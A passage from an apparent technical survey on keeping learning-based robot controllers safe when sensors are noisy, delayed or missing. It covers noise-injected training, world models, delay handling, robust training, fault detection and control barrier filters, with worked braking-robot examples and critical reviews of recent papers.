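Real errors are often linked in time, and some newer models include this. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, limit how much the error can change from one step to the next. The limit grows with the size of the previous error:

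limit now = previous limit + α × size of previous error

Suppose the braking robot's distance error starts at zero with a limit of 1 cm per step, and α is 0.1. If the adversary always uses the full limit, the error grows to 7 cm after five steps and 36 cm after ten, rather like accelerating drift. The method trains a network to predict the highest safety cost that such errors could cause, and keeps this cost below a set limit while the policy learns. In the best case across four tasks, it reduced the safety cost under time-linked errors by a factor of 191 compared with other methods, but such ratios become very large when the lower cost is close to zero.

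Whether linking errors across time makes the worst case milder depends on the task. A limit on sudden changes in the error could prevent the single false "clear" that sends the robot at the crossing off too early, but it does little for the braking robot if a constant offset has time to build up.

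## Training policies to act on poor information

Training against an adversary takes a lot of computation, so many designers instead train with sensor errors drawn at random from a list of likely faults. They may also give the policy a memory or a record of its recent actions, or use the simulator's true state to guide training. Each method helps with some errors but depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real sensor.

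### Random errors in the simulator

The simplest method adds sensor faults to the simulator:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws the faults that will last, such as an offset, a delay or a crooked camera.
2. At each step, it adds fresh random noise to the reading and sometimes deletes the reading altogether.
3. The policy receives the corrupted reading, but the program computes the reward from the true state.
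4. The learning algorithm updates the policy as usual.

The policy receives no information about which faults the program has drawn, so it learns the action with the best average result over all the faults that could have produced its reading.

That average depends on how long the errors last as well as on their size. Suppose the designers retrain the braking robot in a simulator with the 0.15 s sensor delay, which makes every estimate 0.30 m too long, and with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation σ of 0.10 m. A collision costs 100 points, and each metre that the robot stops short of the obstacle costs 1 point. If the robot brakes at an estimate of T, its margin m is T − 1.3 m. When each error lasts for a whole approach, the expected cost is approximately

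100 Q(m/σ) + m

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. The cost is lowest at a margin of 0.35 m, so the robot learns to brake at 1.65 m and collides in about 0.03% of approaches.

If the simulator instead redraws the error every 0.1 m of travel, braking later is less risky, because one good reading is enough to stop the robot. The best threshold is then 1.54 m, and the robot collides in 0.02% of simulated approaches. On a physical robot whose errors last for a whole approach, the same threshold leads to collisions in 0.8% of approaches, because the simulator matches the size of the real errors but not their duration. The robot hand of Pei and colleagues had much the same weakness. It was trained on random noise and coped far worse with constant offsets.

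Missing readings are another problem, because the software still has to pass some number to the policy. If it substitutes zero, the braking robot stops for an obstacle that isn't there, and if it substitutes the rangefinder's maximum distance, the robot drives on as if the path were clear. A policy trained with a separate input that marks missing readings avoids both mistakes.

In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, Rehberg and Alexis (2026) used such a marker for a drone. They trained its policy on random layouts of one to four depth cameras pointing in any compass direction. Software merged the measurements into one map of distances around the drone, and a second map marked which directions had a measurement. In simulated tests with new layouts of up to seven cameras, the success rate rose from 78% to 95% as the cameras covered more of the surroundings.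 The policy also coped when a physical drone suddenly lost one camera but still had others. This makes sense, since the maps then look like those from a training layout with fewer cameras.

### Caution, indifference and gambling

Training on noise is often supposed to make a policy careful. For the braking robot it does, as long as the errors last for a whole approach and the reward stays the same:

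| Standard deviation of the error | Learned threshold | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 1.48 m | 0.01% |
| 0.10 m | 1.65 m | 0.03% |
| 0.20 m | 1.95 m | 0.06% |

The robot brakes earlier when its sensor is worse, but not early enough to keep the collision rate constant, because it also loses points for stopping short.

A policy can also learn to mostly ignore its sensor. Suppose the obstacle's distance from the start in the simulator averages 5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the rangefinder's error has a standard deviation of 1 m. The best estimate moves only 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2 of the way from 5 m to the reading. If the rangefinder returns 3 m, a well-trained policy acts as if the obstacle were 4.6 m away. This is correct in the simulator but dangerous in a building where obstacles can stand anywhere. Designers who add a lot of noise therefore also need to vary the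 surroundings widely.

Policies are most likely to gamble when sensor readings disappear. Suppose the penalty is 5 points for stopping to wait for the sensor and still 100 for a collision. Driving on is then better when the chance of an obstacle is below 5%. If the simulator deletes readings at random, and an obstacle is in the way 2% of those times, the policy learns to drive on. In a real corridor, readings may stop because a person has stepped in front of the sensor. If an obstacle is present in 20% of the gaps, driving on loses an average of 20 points. A similar imbalance between the penalties for stopping and crashing led the policies of Wisniewski and colleagues to keep driving without readings.

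Training with noise is therefore not enough. The same noise can produce any of these policies, depending on the reward and how the simulator links the noise to danger.

### Memory

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each new observation. In principle these numbers can work like a belief, but ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts them only to increase the reward. A *world model* is also trained to predict the next sensor readings, which makes it more likely to keep track of objects that are temporarily out of sight.

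The football robot of Gao and colleagues used a world model that treats seen and unseen balls differently. At each step it does the following:

1. Predict. The network combines its memory with the robot's last action and current position, and computes a probability distribution over a set of hidden numbers that describe the situation.
2. Correct, but only if the camera sees the ball. A second part of the network then adjusts the distribution to fit the ball's measured position. Otherwise the prediction stands.
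3. Act. The policy receives the memory, the centre and spread of the distribution, and the size of any correction.

This resembles a Kalman filter whose equations are learned from data. To train it, the researchers hid the ball in recorded sequences for 6 to 36 steps at a time, or 0.2 to 1.2 seconds at the nominal control rate. The network still had to predict the ball's recorded position up to 40 steps ahead.

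All the methods compared used the same 50 demonstrations, and each learning method had 7,000 steps of practice on the physical robot. The final test allowed up to four minutes per goal and included two ball positions that had not occurred in training.

| Method | Goals in training | Success in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 9 | 100% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 4 | 80% |
| No memory | 0 | 0% |
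| Copying the demonstrations | 0 | 0% |

The abstract gives the training time as 30 minutes, but the world model's full run lasted 62. With five attempts and apparently one training run per method, the difference between 80% and 100% is a single goal. The difference between memory and no memory is much more convincing, and simulations support it. In simulation, the team trained each learning method five times and tested it on 330 attempts at each stage. From 20,000 steps onwards, the average success rate was 79% for the world model, 64% for the recurrent network and 0.6% without memory. By 100,000 steps the two memory methods were about equal, so the world model's main advantage was faster learning, which matters a great deal when a person has to put the ball back for every attempt.

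The world model's only training targets are the ball positions that the robot's own tracker reported, so if the tracker always places the ball 10 cm too far to the left, the model learns to predict the same wrong position.

The length of the gaps in training also matters. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) trained a shared memory on recordings of robot-arm tasks to reconstruct observations and copy an expert's actions. With half of the observations missing, its policies kept 65% to 80% of their peak performance, while the baselines kept 10% to 30%. But each observation went missing independently, so the average gap was two steps, and the chance of any given ten in a row being missing was 1 in 1,024. Blocking a sensor for one second removes 20 consecutive readings from a robot that takes 20 a second. The hidden sequences in the football project are better training for gaps that long.

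*From Pixels to Cooperation* (Akin, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller loss for a world model that combined images and sound. Two simulated agents had to find a beacon in a maze, and only one of them could hear it. When the researchers blanked half of the audio readings, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%. In a version that joined the agents' data end to end, it fell from 82.1% to 30.9%. The paper attributes the difference to the world model's memory, but both versions had the same memory, so memory does not explain it. The paper also places several universities in the wrong parts of India and cites the same references for unrelated claims, so its figures deserve little confidence.

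### Delayed and out-of-order readings

If every observation is exactly Δ steps old, the policy can compensate by also receiving the actions it has taken since:

xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁)

The old state and the later actions determine the probabilities of the current state, so this longer input is Markov. The braking robot takes 20 steps a second and has a 0.15 s delay, so its policy needs the last three actions, from which it can learn how far the robot has driven. These actions contain no information about what a person in the corridor has done in the meantime, so the old state also has to include the person's speed, or the policy has to estimate it from several earlier distances.

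The input grows quickly with the delay. The simulated walker Ant takes eight motor commands per step, so a delay of 20 steps adds 160 numbers to the 27 that describe its state. A policy with a larger input usually needs more training data.

Random delays are harder, because readings can arrive in the wrong order or several at once. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes holding back every observation until it is as old as the longest possible delay, which makes the delay constant. In tests on six simulated machines, the average score was 0.91 with delays of up to 5 steps and 0.81 with delays of up to 10, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained without delay. Returns were nearly the same as with a truly constant delay of the maximum length.

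However, the method wastes fresh information. If delays range from 0.05 s to 0.25 s, the policy always acts on data 0.25 s old. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 38 cm in that time, compared with 8 cm in 0.05 s. The method also needs a firm upper limit on the delay, which a wireless network may not provide. With delays of up to 20 steps, the method scored 567 points at balancing a pole, while an older method that predicted the current state one step at a time scored 934.

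Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, use each reading as soon as it arrives. Their software stores recent observations with their time stamps, along with a copy of the belief from just before the earliest missing one. Suppose readings 1, 2 and 4 have arrived but reading 3 is late:

1. The software starts from the saved belief at step 2.
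2. It predicts step 3 from the robot's action alone.
3. It predicts step 4 and corrects that prediction with reading 4.
4. When reading 3 arrives, it returns to step 2 and repeats the calculation with both readings.

The software has to go back over its stored readings because a late reading can change the meaning of those taken after it. Karamzade and colleagues give the example of a state that depends on whether a signal has been "on" an odd or even number of times. If one reading is missing, the odds stay at fifty-fifty no matter how many later readings arrive. When the missing reading does arrive, the software needs the stored later readings to work out the answer.

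They added this filter to the world-model algorithm DreamerV3 and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images. Each attempt lasted 50 steps, and the delays were close to 20 steps.

| Task | Success with the latest available image | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Reach a point | 25% | 100% |
| Press a button past a wall | 12% | 91% |
| Slide a plate | 5% | 45% |

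With delays of at most 5 steps, acting on the latest image was good enough for most tasks and did slightly better than the filter on the button task, with 99% against 90%. A policy that stood still until a new image arrived succeeded reliably only at closing the drawer. In tests with delays of up to 20 steps on six simulated walkers and other machines with full state readings, the filter had the highest average return on only three.

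The same study tested the policies with delays that differed from those in training. All policies trained with delays spread evenly between 0 and 20 steps. The filter performed markedly better when delays were limited to between 0 and 10 steps, and its performance remained stable with delays of 10 to 20 steps. A version that passed the received readings to the network without modelling the delays gained little from shorter delays and got much worse with longer ones. Because all the tested delays lay within the training range, the results don't show what would happen with a delay of 30 steps.

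Some of the benefit comes from the filter alone. On HalfCheetah with delays of up to 10 steps, a policy trained without delays that used the filter only in operation earned 2,642 points, compared with 4,985 for one trained with delays. On the simulated humanoid, the two policies scored almost the same. The approach still depends on accurate time stamps, and it needs a good predictive model because small prediction errors add up over a long gap.

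### Using the true state only in training

The critic, which predicts returns during training, can use information that the deployed robot won't have. If the critic receives the true distance to the obstacle, it can evaluate whether braking was a good decision even when the policy's reading was wrong, which gives the policy a clearer training signal.

This usually requires a simulator, but delayed readings are an exception because the true state arrives later. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) matched each action, after the episode ended, with the observation that arrived τ steps later, where τ is the fixed delay. The critic received both this matched state and the old observation, while the policy received only the old observation. They built on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous control.

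The experiments covered eight simulated tasks with delays of 0 to 16 steps, with 20 training runs per policy and 20 test episodes per run. The scores below combine the results for all delays on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | SAC | Hindsight critic | SAC with past actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Reacher | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
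| Inverted pendulum | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The hindsight critic did better than past actions in four of the eight tasks and worse in the other four. Its practical advantage is that it leaves the robot's software unchanged. But it cannot give the policy missing information, and with delays of 16 steps it too learned poorly. Neither aid helped with the inverted pendulum, a pole that the machine must keep upright. The task is possible with delays, since Lee and colleagues balanced such a pole almost as well with delays of up to 10 steps as with none.

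The matching works only if the delay is fixed or the readings have time stamps. It also corrects only the delay. If the rangefinder always reads 0.3 m too long, the "true" distance that the critic receives in hindsight is also 0.3 m too long.

#### Learning to look

Copying a teacher policy often speeds up learning, but a teacher that acts on the true state never needs to look for information.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a lost robot that cannot tell whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. Suppose it should turn left on the fourth floor and right on the seventh, and that it gains 10 points for the correct turn, loses 10 for the wrong turn, and loses 1 for driving to a sign to read the floor number.

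| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher that has the floor number | 10 |
| Student that copies the teacher without reading the sign | 0 |
| Policy that reads the sign first | 9 |

The teacher turns immediately, so none of its demonstrations includes a trip to the sign. The student can only learn that left and right are equally common, however many demonstrations it sees. This is an extreme case of the mismatch that Marangola and colleagues suspected when their camera-based students did much worse than a policy trained directly on images.

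A student that continues with reinforcement learning can discover the sign by trial and error. A privileged critic helps with this only if it also receives what the policy has observed. Reading the sign doesn't change the state of the building, so a critic that receives only that state predicts the same return before and after the robot reads it. Reading the sign then appears to waste 1 point. López and Cruz avoid this kind of error by giving their critic the policy's observation along with the matched state.

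Many designers directly reward a robot for keeping what matters in view. Gao and colleagues deducted points when the football robot lost sight of the ball, up to 0.5 per step after half a second, and rewarded it for facing the ball. Rehberg and Alexis rewarded their drone for flying in directions that its cameras covered. They also penalized it for approaching obstacles too fast, but only obstacles that the cameras had measured, so without the reward, flying into a blind spot would carry no penalty until the drone hit something. Such rewards require the designer to work out in advance what the robot will need to see, since a reward for watching the ball does not teach a robot to check behind itself for people.

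### Training for the worst conditions

Ordinary training can produce a policy that performs poorly in rare conditions, because they have little effect on the average cost. Suppose the braking robot's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 m on 90% of days and 0.20 m on the other 10%, when the floor is wet and reflective. With the same costs as before, the threshold with the lowest average cost is 1.79 m, and the robot collides in 0.7% of approaches on wet days. *Distributionally robust* training minimizes the cost in the worst group of conditions. This raises the threshold to 1.95 m and cuts collisions on wet days to 0.06%, but the robot then stops 16 cm further from obstacles, even on dry days. If the robot could detect the wet floor, it could brake at 1.48 m on dry days and 1.95 m on wet ones.

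Training for the worst group is milder than training against an adversary, because the errors within each group remain random. But the designer has to include the right groups. If the simulator has no wet floors, training will target the worst of the other groups instead.

In a practical example from Zhang and colleagues, a program for training a simulated boat sorts recorded experience into groups with the same type of sensor noise and computes the average loss in each. It then combines the groups' updates, using weights chosen to reduce the largest loss, and applies the result to the last layer of the network. Applying it to all four layers instead cut the success rate at the highest noise level from 42% to 22%. The loss measures how badly the network predicts returns, so the group with the largest loss is not necessarily the one in which the boat crashes most often.

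The team trained each method nine times and tested it among six obstacles and four whirlpools. At the highest noise level the results were:

| Training and strategy | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, highest expected return | 37% | 57% |
| Worst group, highest expected return | 42% | 55% |
| Ordinary, cautious near obstacles | 31% | 60% |
| Worst group, cautious near obstacles | 30% | 50% |

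The abstract reports 13.51% more successes and 12.28% fewer collisions, but these are relative figures from two different strategies. The strategy with more successes hardly reduced collisions, while the one with fewer collisions reached the goal less often than ordinary training did and ran out of time on about a fifth of its trips. Even the safest version crashed on half of its trips. The reward may partly explain the crashes, because it deducted 50 points for a crash and 1 point for each step. A boat that was unlikely to reach its goal therefore lost fewer points by crashing at once than by drifting for another 51 steps.

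A separate limit on safety violations gives the designer more control over this trade-off. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithms that maximize reward while keeping a safety cost below a set level, and adjusts their predictions to account for uncertainty. During training, it adds noise of ten strengths to each next state, predicts the reward and safety cost for every version, and combines the predictions using learned weights. In theory, the formula gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but in the implementation the paper describes, the basic weights add up to 1, which reduces the formula to an ordinary weighted average. The method's results may therefore come mainly from averaging over noisy copies of the state.

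Wan and colleagues added the method to three safe-learning algorithms and tested them with noisy observations on four tasks, in which a cart balances a pole or a small drone holds its position or follows a path. Across these twelve comparisons, the rate of safety violations fell in nine, stayed the same in two and rose in one. When the drone followed a path, the rate for one algorithm fell from 48% to 28%, a large improvement but still far too high for a real machine. With the same algorithm, the rate rose from 35% to 38% when the cart followed a path. The average return increased in ten of the twelve comparisons, so the policies did not become safer simply by acting more cautiously.

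Another method in the same tests, RAMU, trains risk-averse policies. On the drone's path, it violated the limits 5% of the time, compared with 48% for the ordinary algorithm, but earned a lower return, 176 compared with 218. On the pole-balancing task, RAMU again earned less than the ordinary algorithm but had more violations, 49% compared with 40%. A low return is therefore not evidence that a policy avoids violations, so engineers have to measure them separately.

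## Checking actions when the state is uncertain

Software on the robot can check a policy's inputs and actions during operation, whatever method produced the policy. It can detect unreliable state information, switch the robot to a more cautious mode, or change individual actions before they reach the motors.

### Detecting unreliable information

Consistency tests such as normalized innovation squared (NIS) check the *residual*, the difference between a sensor reading and its predicted value. They miss a constant offset in the sensor's readings, but a second sensor can reveal it.

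Suppose the braking robot has two rangefinders with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of 0.14 m, and an engineer sets the alarm to go off when the difference exceeds three times that, 0.42 m. If one sensor develops an offset of 0.30 m, a single pair of readings triggers the alarm only about one time in five. If the software averages the differences from ten pairs, the three-standard-deviation limit falls to 0.13 m, and the offset will almost certainly trigger the alarm.

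When two distance sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. The robot can act on the shorter distance, which is the safe choice when it approaches an obstacle, or carry a third sensor and use the middle reading. Neither method helps if the sensors have the same fault, as two cameras do in low sun.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Readings from two healthy rangefinders differ by more than the three-standard-deviation limit in 0.27% of checks, or about three false alarms a minute at 20 independent checks a second. Waiting for two more checks to confirm an alarm removes nearly all of these, but the robot travels another 0.2 m in that time.

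### Scoring and repairing images

An *input-quality score* rates the sensor data directly, for example by estimating how noisy an image is. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score can help a robot arm recover from a camera fault. Their benchmark contains 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. The two runs in each pair share the same actions until a change occurs in one of them, such as an object moving or the camera shifting. The changes lowered the success rates of all 14 policies tested, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

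For the recovery test, the team used a single policy, X-VLA, and 300 pairs in which the change added noise and black patches to the images. One version of the software passed the images on untouched. A second, "always-on" version filled in the patches and smoothed the noise in every image. A third, "quality-gated" version did this only if the estimated noise was at least 12 on the 0–255 brightness scale or black patches covered at least 3.5% of the image.

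| Image processing | Success without the fault | Success with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Always-on restoration | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Quality-gated restoration | 67.0% | 47.7% |

Gated restoration closed about a quarter of the gap. It turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. The difference between gated and always-on restoration was 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −3.3 to 4.0), which gives no reason to prefer gating. Gating did save a little computing time on good images, taking 9 ms per check instead of 15 ms.

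The score measures the same kinds of damage that the experiment added. A shifted camera still produces clean, sharp images, so this gate would probably pass them, yet in a separate test a camera shift cut X-VLA's success rate from 68.2% to 12.4%. The team recorded only whether the arm completed its task, not collisions or other safety violations, so the higher success rate is not evidence of safer behaviour.

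Detection is also of little use if the robot cannot act on it quickly. Many of these policies choose several actions at once and carry them all out before they use another image. In the restoration test, X-VLA used new images only once every 30 actions. But using new images more often lowered its success rate after a change, from 39.2% when it planned and carried out 16 actions at a time to 10.8% when it planned and carried out 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, comparing each new observation with a prediction and then continuing, discarding the queued actions or stopping.

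### Slowing down, looking again, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is often the best first response because it shortens the robot's stopping distance. A simple rule limits the braking robot to speeds from which it can stop within the estimated distance minus three standard deviations. At an estimated 1.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, the limit is 2.5 m/s. After five missing readings, the standard deviation is 0.51 m and the limit drops to 0.5 m/s. A robot already moving at 2 m/s cannot comply at once, so it has to brake as hard as it can.

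A slower robot also collects more information per metre. A robot that takes 20 readings a second gets 10 readings per metre at 2 m/s and 40 at 0.5 m/s. But to deal with a constant offset or a blocked view, the robot needs a different kind of information, which it may get by moving sideways, turning its camera or touching the object.

If that fails, the software can hand over to a simpler controller, but this helps only if that controller does not need the information that has failed. A controller that creeps forward until a bumper touches something can work without a rangefinder, but a hand-written braking rule is no safer than the policy it replaces if both use the same distance estimate. The software should also hand control back only after the estimate has been good for some time. Otherwise the robot may alternate between the two controllers, much as the vehicles of de Priester and colleagues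 alternated between two sides of an obstacle. A person can also be the fallback, but that person may stop watching the road, as happened in the Tempe crash.

Stopping is the usual last resort, but it is sometimes dangerous. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a vehicle that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train. Suppose a forklift follows the braking robot at 2 m/s, its driver takes 0.5 s to react, and it brakes at 1 m/s². The forklift needs 3 m to stop and the robot needs only 1 m, so an emergency stop causes a collision if the forklift is less than 2 m behind. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation in advance and check that the robot can carry it out with the sensors that still work. Hovering, for example, is a poor fallback for a drone that has lost its position estimate.

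### Control barrier functions

A *safety filter* checks each action that the policy proposes and changes it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which gives every state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or positive if it is safe. For the braking robot, let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the speed and u the braking command, from 0 to 2 m/s². A suitable function is

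h = d − v²/4

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop.

The method applies to machines whose equations of motion have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here f describes how the state x changes when u is zero, and g(x)u is the change that the action adds. The rate at which h changes then also has two parts: L_f h, which does not depend on the action, and L_g h·u, which does. The filter requires that

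L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. If the machine starts in a safe state and the condition always holds, it stays safe.

For the braking robot, L_f h is −v and L_g h is v/2. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

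u ≥ 2 − 4h/v

At 2 m/s, this requires no braking at 2.0 m from the obstacle, 0.4 m/s² at 1.8 m, and full braking at 1.0 m. The filter chooses the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the policy's proposal, meaning it minimizes (u − u_policy)². If the policy proposes no braking at 1.8 m, the filter brakes at 0.4 m/s². If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. With several motors, the filter must solve a small optimization problem at each step, which takes well under a millisecond on a modern computer.

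The filter needs no knowledge of how the policy works, but it does need good equations of motion and, above all, the true state.

### What happens when the filter uses an estimate

Suppose the estimated distance is always 0.30 m too long and a faulty policy never brakes. The filter calculates h from the estimate, so its value of h is also 0.30 m too high. When the true h reaches zero and the robot needs its full braking power, the filter still calculates a margin of 0.30 m and brakes more gently. Starting at 2 m/s, the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. With a correct estimate, the robot would not have hit the obstacle.

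If the error cannot exceed a known bound ε, the simplest fix is again to act on the shortest possible distance, the estimate minus ε. Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) did the equivalent for a learned drone-racing policy in *Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty*. They enlarged each gate's frame to cover every position it could have within the error bound, and filtered the policy's commands so that the drone would avoid the enlarged frame. In simulation, the drone was safer with the filter than without it, especially on difficult tracks.

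For the braking robot, this repair is enough as long as the bound is correct, because braking is the right action wherever the obstacle is. Steering is harder because the obstacle's position determines whether the robot should go left or right. An error in the estimated position can therefore change which action is safe, as well as how much of it the robot needs.

### Tightening the condition at the estimate

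One group of methods evaluates the condition at the estimate x̂ and demands something extra:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ρ

The methods differ in how they choose ρ. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) sets ρ to ε(K₁ + K₂ + K₃|u|), where K₁, K₂ and K₃ limit how fast L_f h, α(h) and L_g h, respectively, can change with the state. If the bound ε is correct and some action always satisfies the condition, the machine stays safe.

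Sometimes no action satisfies the tightened condition, although a safe one exists. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example with a single state variable x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The estimate is 1 and the true value lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The tightened condition then requires |u| to be less than zero, which is impossible. Yet u = 2 satisfies the original condition at every value in the range. The tightened condition fails because it combines the worst cases of each term, which occur at different values of x.

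Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, choose ρ without using an error bound at all:

ρ = γ₁|L_g h| + γ₂|L_g h|²

The designer picks the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. The machine keeps to its original limits as long as estimation errors change the action by no more than γ₁. Larger action errors let h fall below zero. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 and α(h) = 2h, for example, an action error of 0.6 lets h fall to −0.1. An engineer still needs an error bound to determine which case applies. The guarantee that a suitable action exists also assumes that the motors have no limits. The braking robot already needs its full braking power at h = 0, so it cannot satisfy a tighter condition there.

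Fixed constants are too cautious when the estimate is good and too weak when it is poor. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust them during operation. Their software samples states within the current error bound, calculates how much the command would differ between them, and chooses the constants that minimize the possible violation. They used the method on a tracked robot that estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. Since the software checks only a sample of states, it can miss the worst one.

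### Checking every possible state

A more direct approach is to accept an action only if it satisfies the original condition at every state within the error bound. This gives infinitely many conditions, which Tan and colleagues found a way to combine. Each possible state gives a pair of values, L_g h (the action's effect) and the sum of the other terms. The team proved that making the set of these pairs convex by filling it in, like stretching a rubber band around it, rules out no additional actions. If the resulting shape is a polygon or an ellipse, or their equivalent in more dimensions, a computer can find the best safe action exactly. In the example above, this approach accepts u = 2.

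Filters of this type can stop a robot in front of an obstacle that it could easily pass. Suppose a robot has to drive around a post and can choose its velocity directly, and h is the squared distance to the post's centre minus a constant. A leftward velocity u changes h at a rate of 2yu, where y is how far the robot is to the left of the post's centre line. The estimate of y is 0.1 m and the error is at most 0.2 m, so the robot may be anywhere from 0.1 m right of the line to 0.3 m left of it. Steering left increases h if the robot is on the left but reduces it if the robot is on the right, and steering right does the opposite. No sideways movement is sure to increase h, so the filter can only slow the robot down.

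The filter can even run out of acceptable actions. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) describes a system with ẋ = x + u, which drifts away from zero and has to stay between −1 and 1. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the condition is 1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0. If the estimate is 0 and the error can be 0.6, the true state could be 0.6, which requires u to be below −0.067, or −0.6, which requires u to be above 0.067. No action meets both requirements, although the estimate is in the middle of the safe range. In a simulation of another system, the filter itself repeatedly led the system into a region where no action was acceptable.

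The proposed remedy is a second barrier function that keeps the system in states where the action's effect always has the same sign. In the example of the robot and the post, the robot would commit to one side early and stay there. The proof covers systems with a single command of unlimited size, so it does not yet apply to most real robots.

### A mixed condition and a learned one

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, combine the two approaches. Their condition uses the worst possible state for the terms that the action cannot change, and the estimate for the action's effect:

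min over s of [L_f h(s) + α(h(s))] + L_g h(x̂)·u ≥ 0

where s ranges over all states within the error bound. At the post, the filter now steers left, because the estimate is left of the centre line. The worst-case terms make it keep a larger distance in case that is wrong.

The remaining risk is that the action has a less favourable effect at the true state than at the estimate. After choosing an action, the software can calculate the largest possible shortfall:

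G(u) = L_g h(x̂)·u − min over s of L_g h(s)·u

The method's certificate is that if the left side of the mixed condition is at least G(u), the original condition holds at every possible state. For the robot steering left at 0.5 m/s, the effect is 0.1 at the estimate and −0.1 in the worst case, so G(u) is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2.

The certificate is least likely to hold when the filter overrides the policy, which is when it matters most. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, and this normally leaves no margin. Without a margin, the certificate holds only if G is zero, as it is for the braking robot when its speed is known. A designer could require a larger margin, but the robot would become more cautious.

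Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to supply the extra term ρ. They first trained it to imitate the mixed condition, then adjusted it in simulated runs, penalizing unsafe states, large changes to the policy's commands and unnecessary tightening. The learned filter is faster and less cautious, but it has no formal guarantee.

The team compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has 12 components. It had to fly past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m while its state estimate had a constant random offset. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs per filter with the error parameter set to 0.30. (In a simpler two-dimensional test, this setting allowed position errors of up to 0.30 m in each direction.)

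| Filter | Unsafe runs | Out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed tightening, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed tightening, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive tightening | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Mixed condition | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
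| Learned | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

With the error parameter at 0.10, even the standard filter was unsafe in only 0.1% of runs, so the choice of filter matters mainly when errors are large. The filter that checks every state was as safe as the two new ones. Its main disadvantage here was computing time, because at 45 ms per step it could run only about 22 times a second. No unsafe runs in 1,000 means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.3% under these conditions.

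The team compared the learned filter with the standard one on a physical robot dog, a Unitree Go2. The robot's estimate of how far it had walked was up to 18% too short, and the team added a sideways offset of 15 cm. The robot collided in 3 of 10 trials with the standard filter and in none of 10 with the learned filter. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the standard filter about one time in ten.

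### Barrier functions on beliefs

The methods so far assume that the error never exceeds a fixed bound, but a Kalman filter reports a distribution, which has no such limit. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, therefore define the barrier function on the belief. For the braking robot with a known speed, it would be

h_b = d̂ − v²/4 − zσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the distance estimate and z depends on the accepted risk. For a 1% risk, z is 2.33. The filter then treats the obstacle as 0.23 m closer than estimated when σ is 0.10 m, and as 1.19 m closer when σ is 0.51 m. As readings go missing, the robot brakes earlier without any separate alarm.

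The 1% applies to each moment separately, so the risk accumulates, as it did for the robot at the crossing. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation over 20 critical moments could be as high as 18%.

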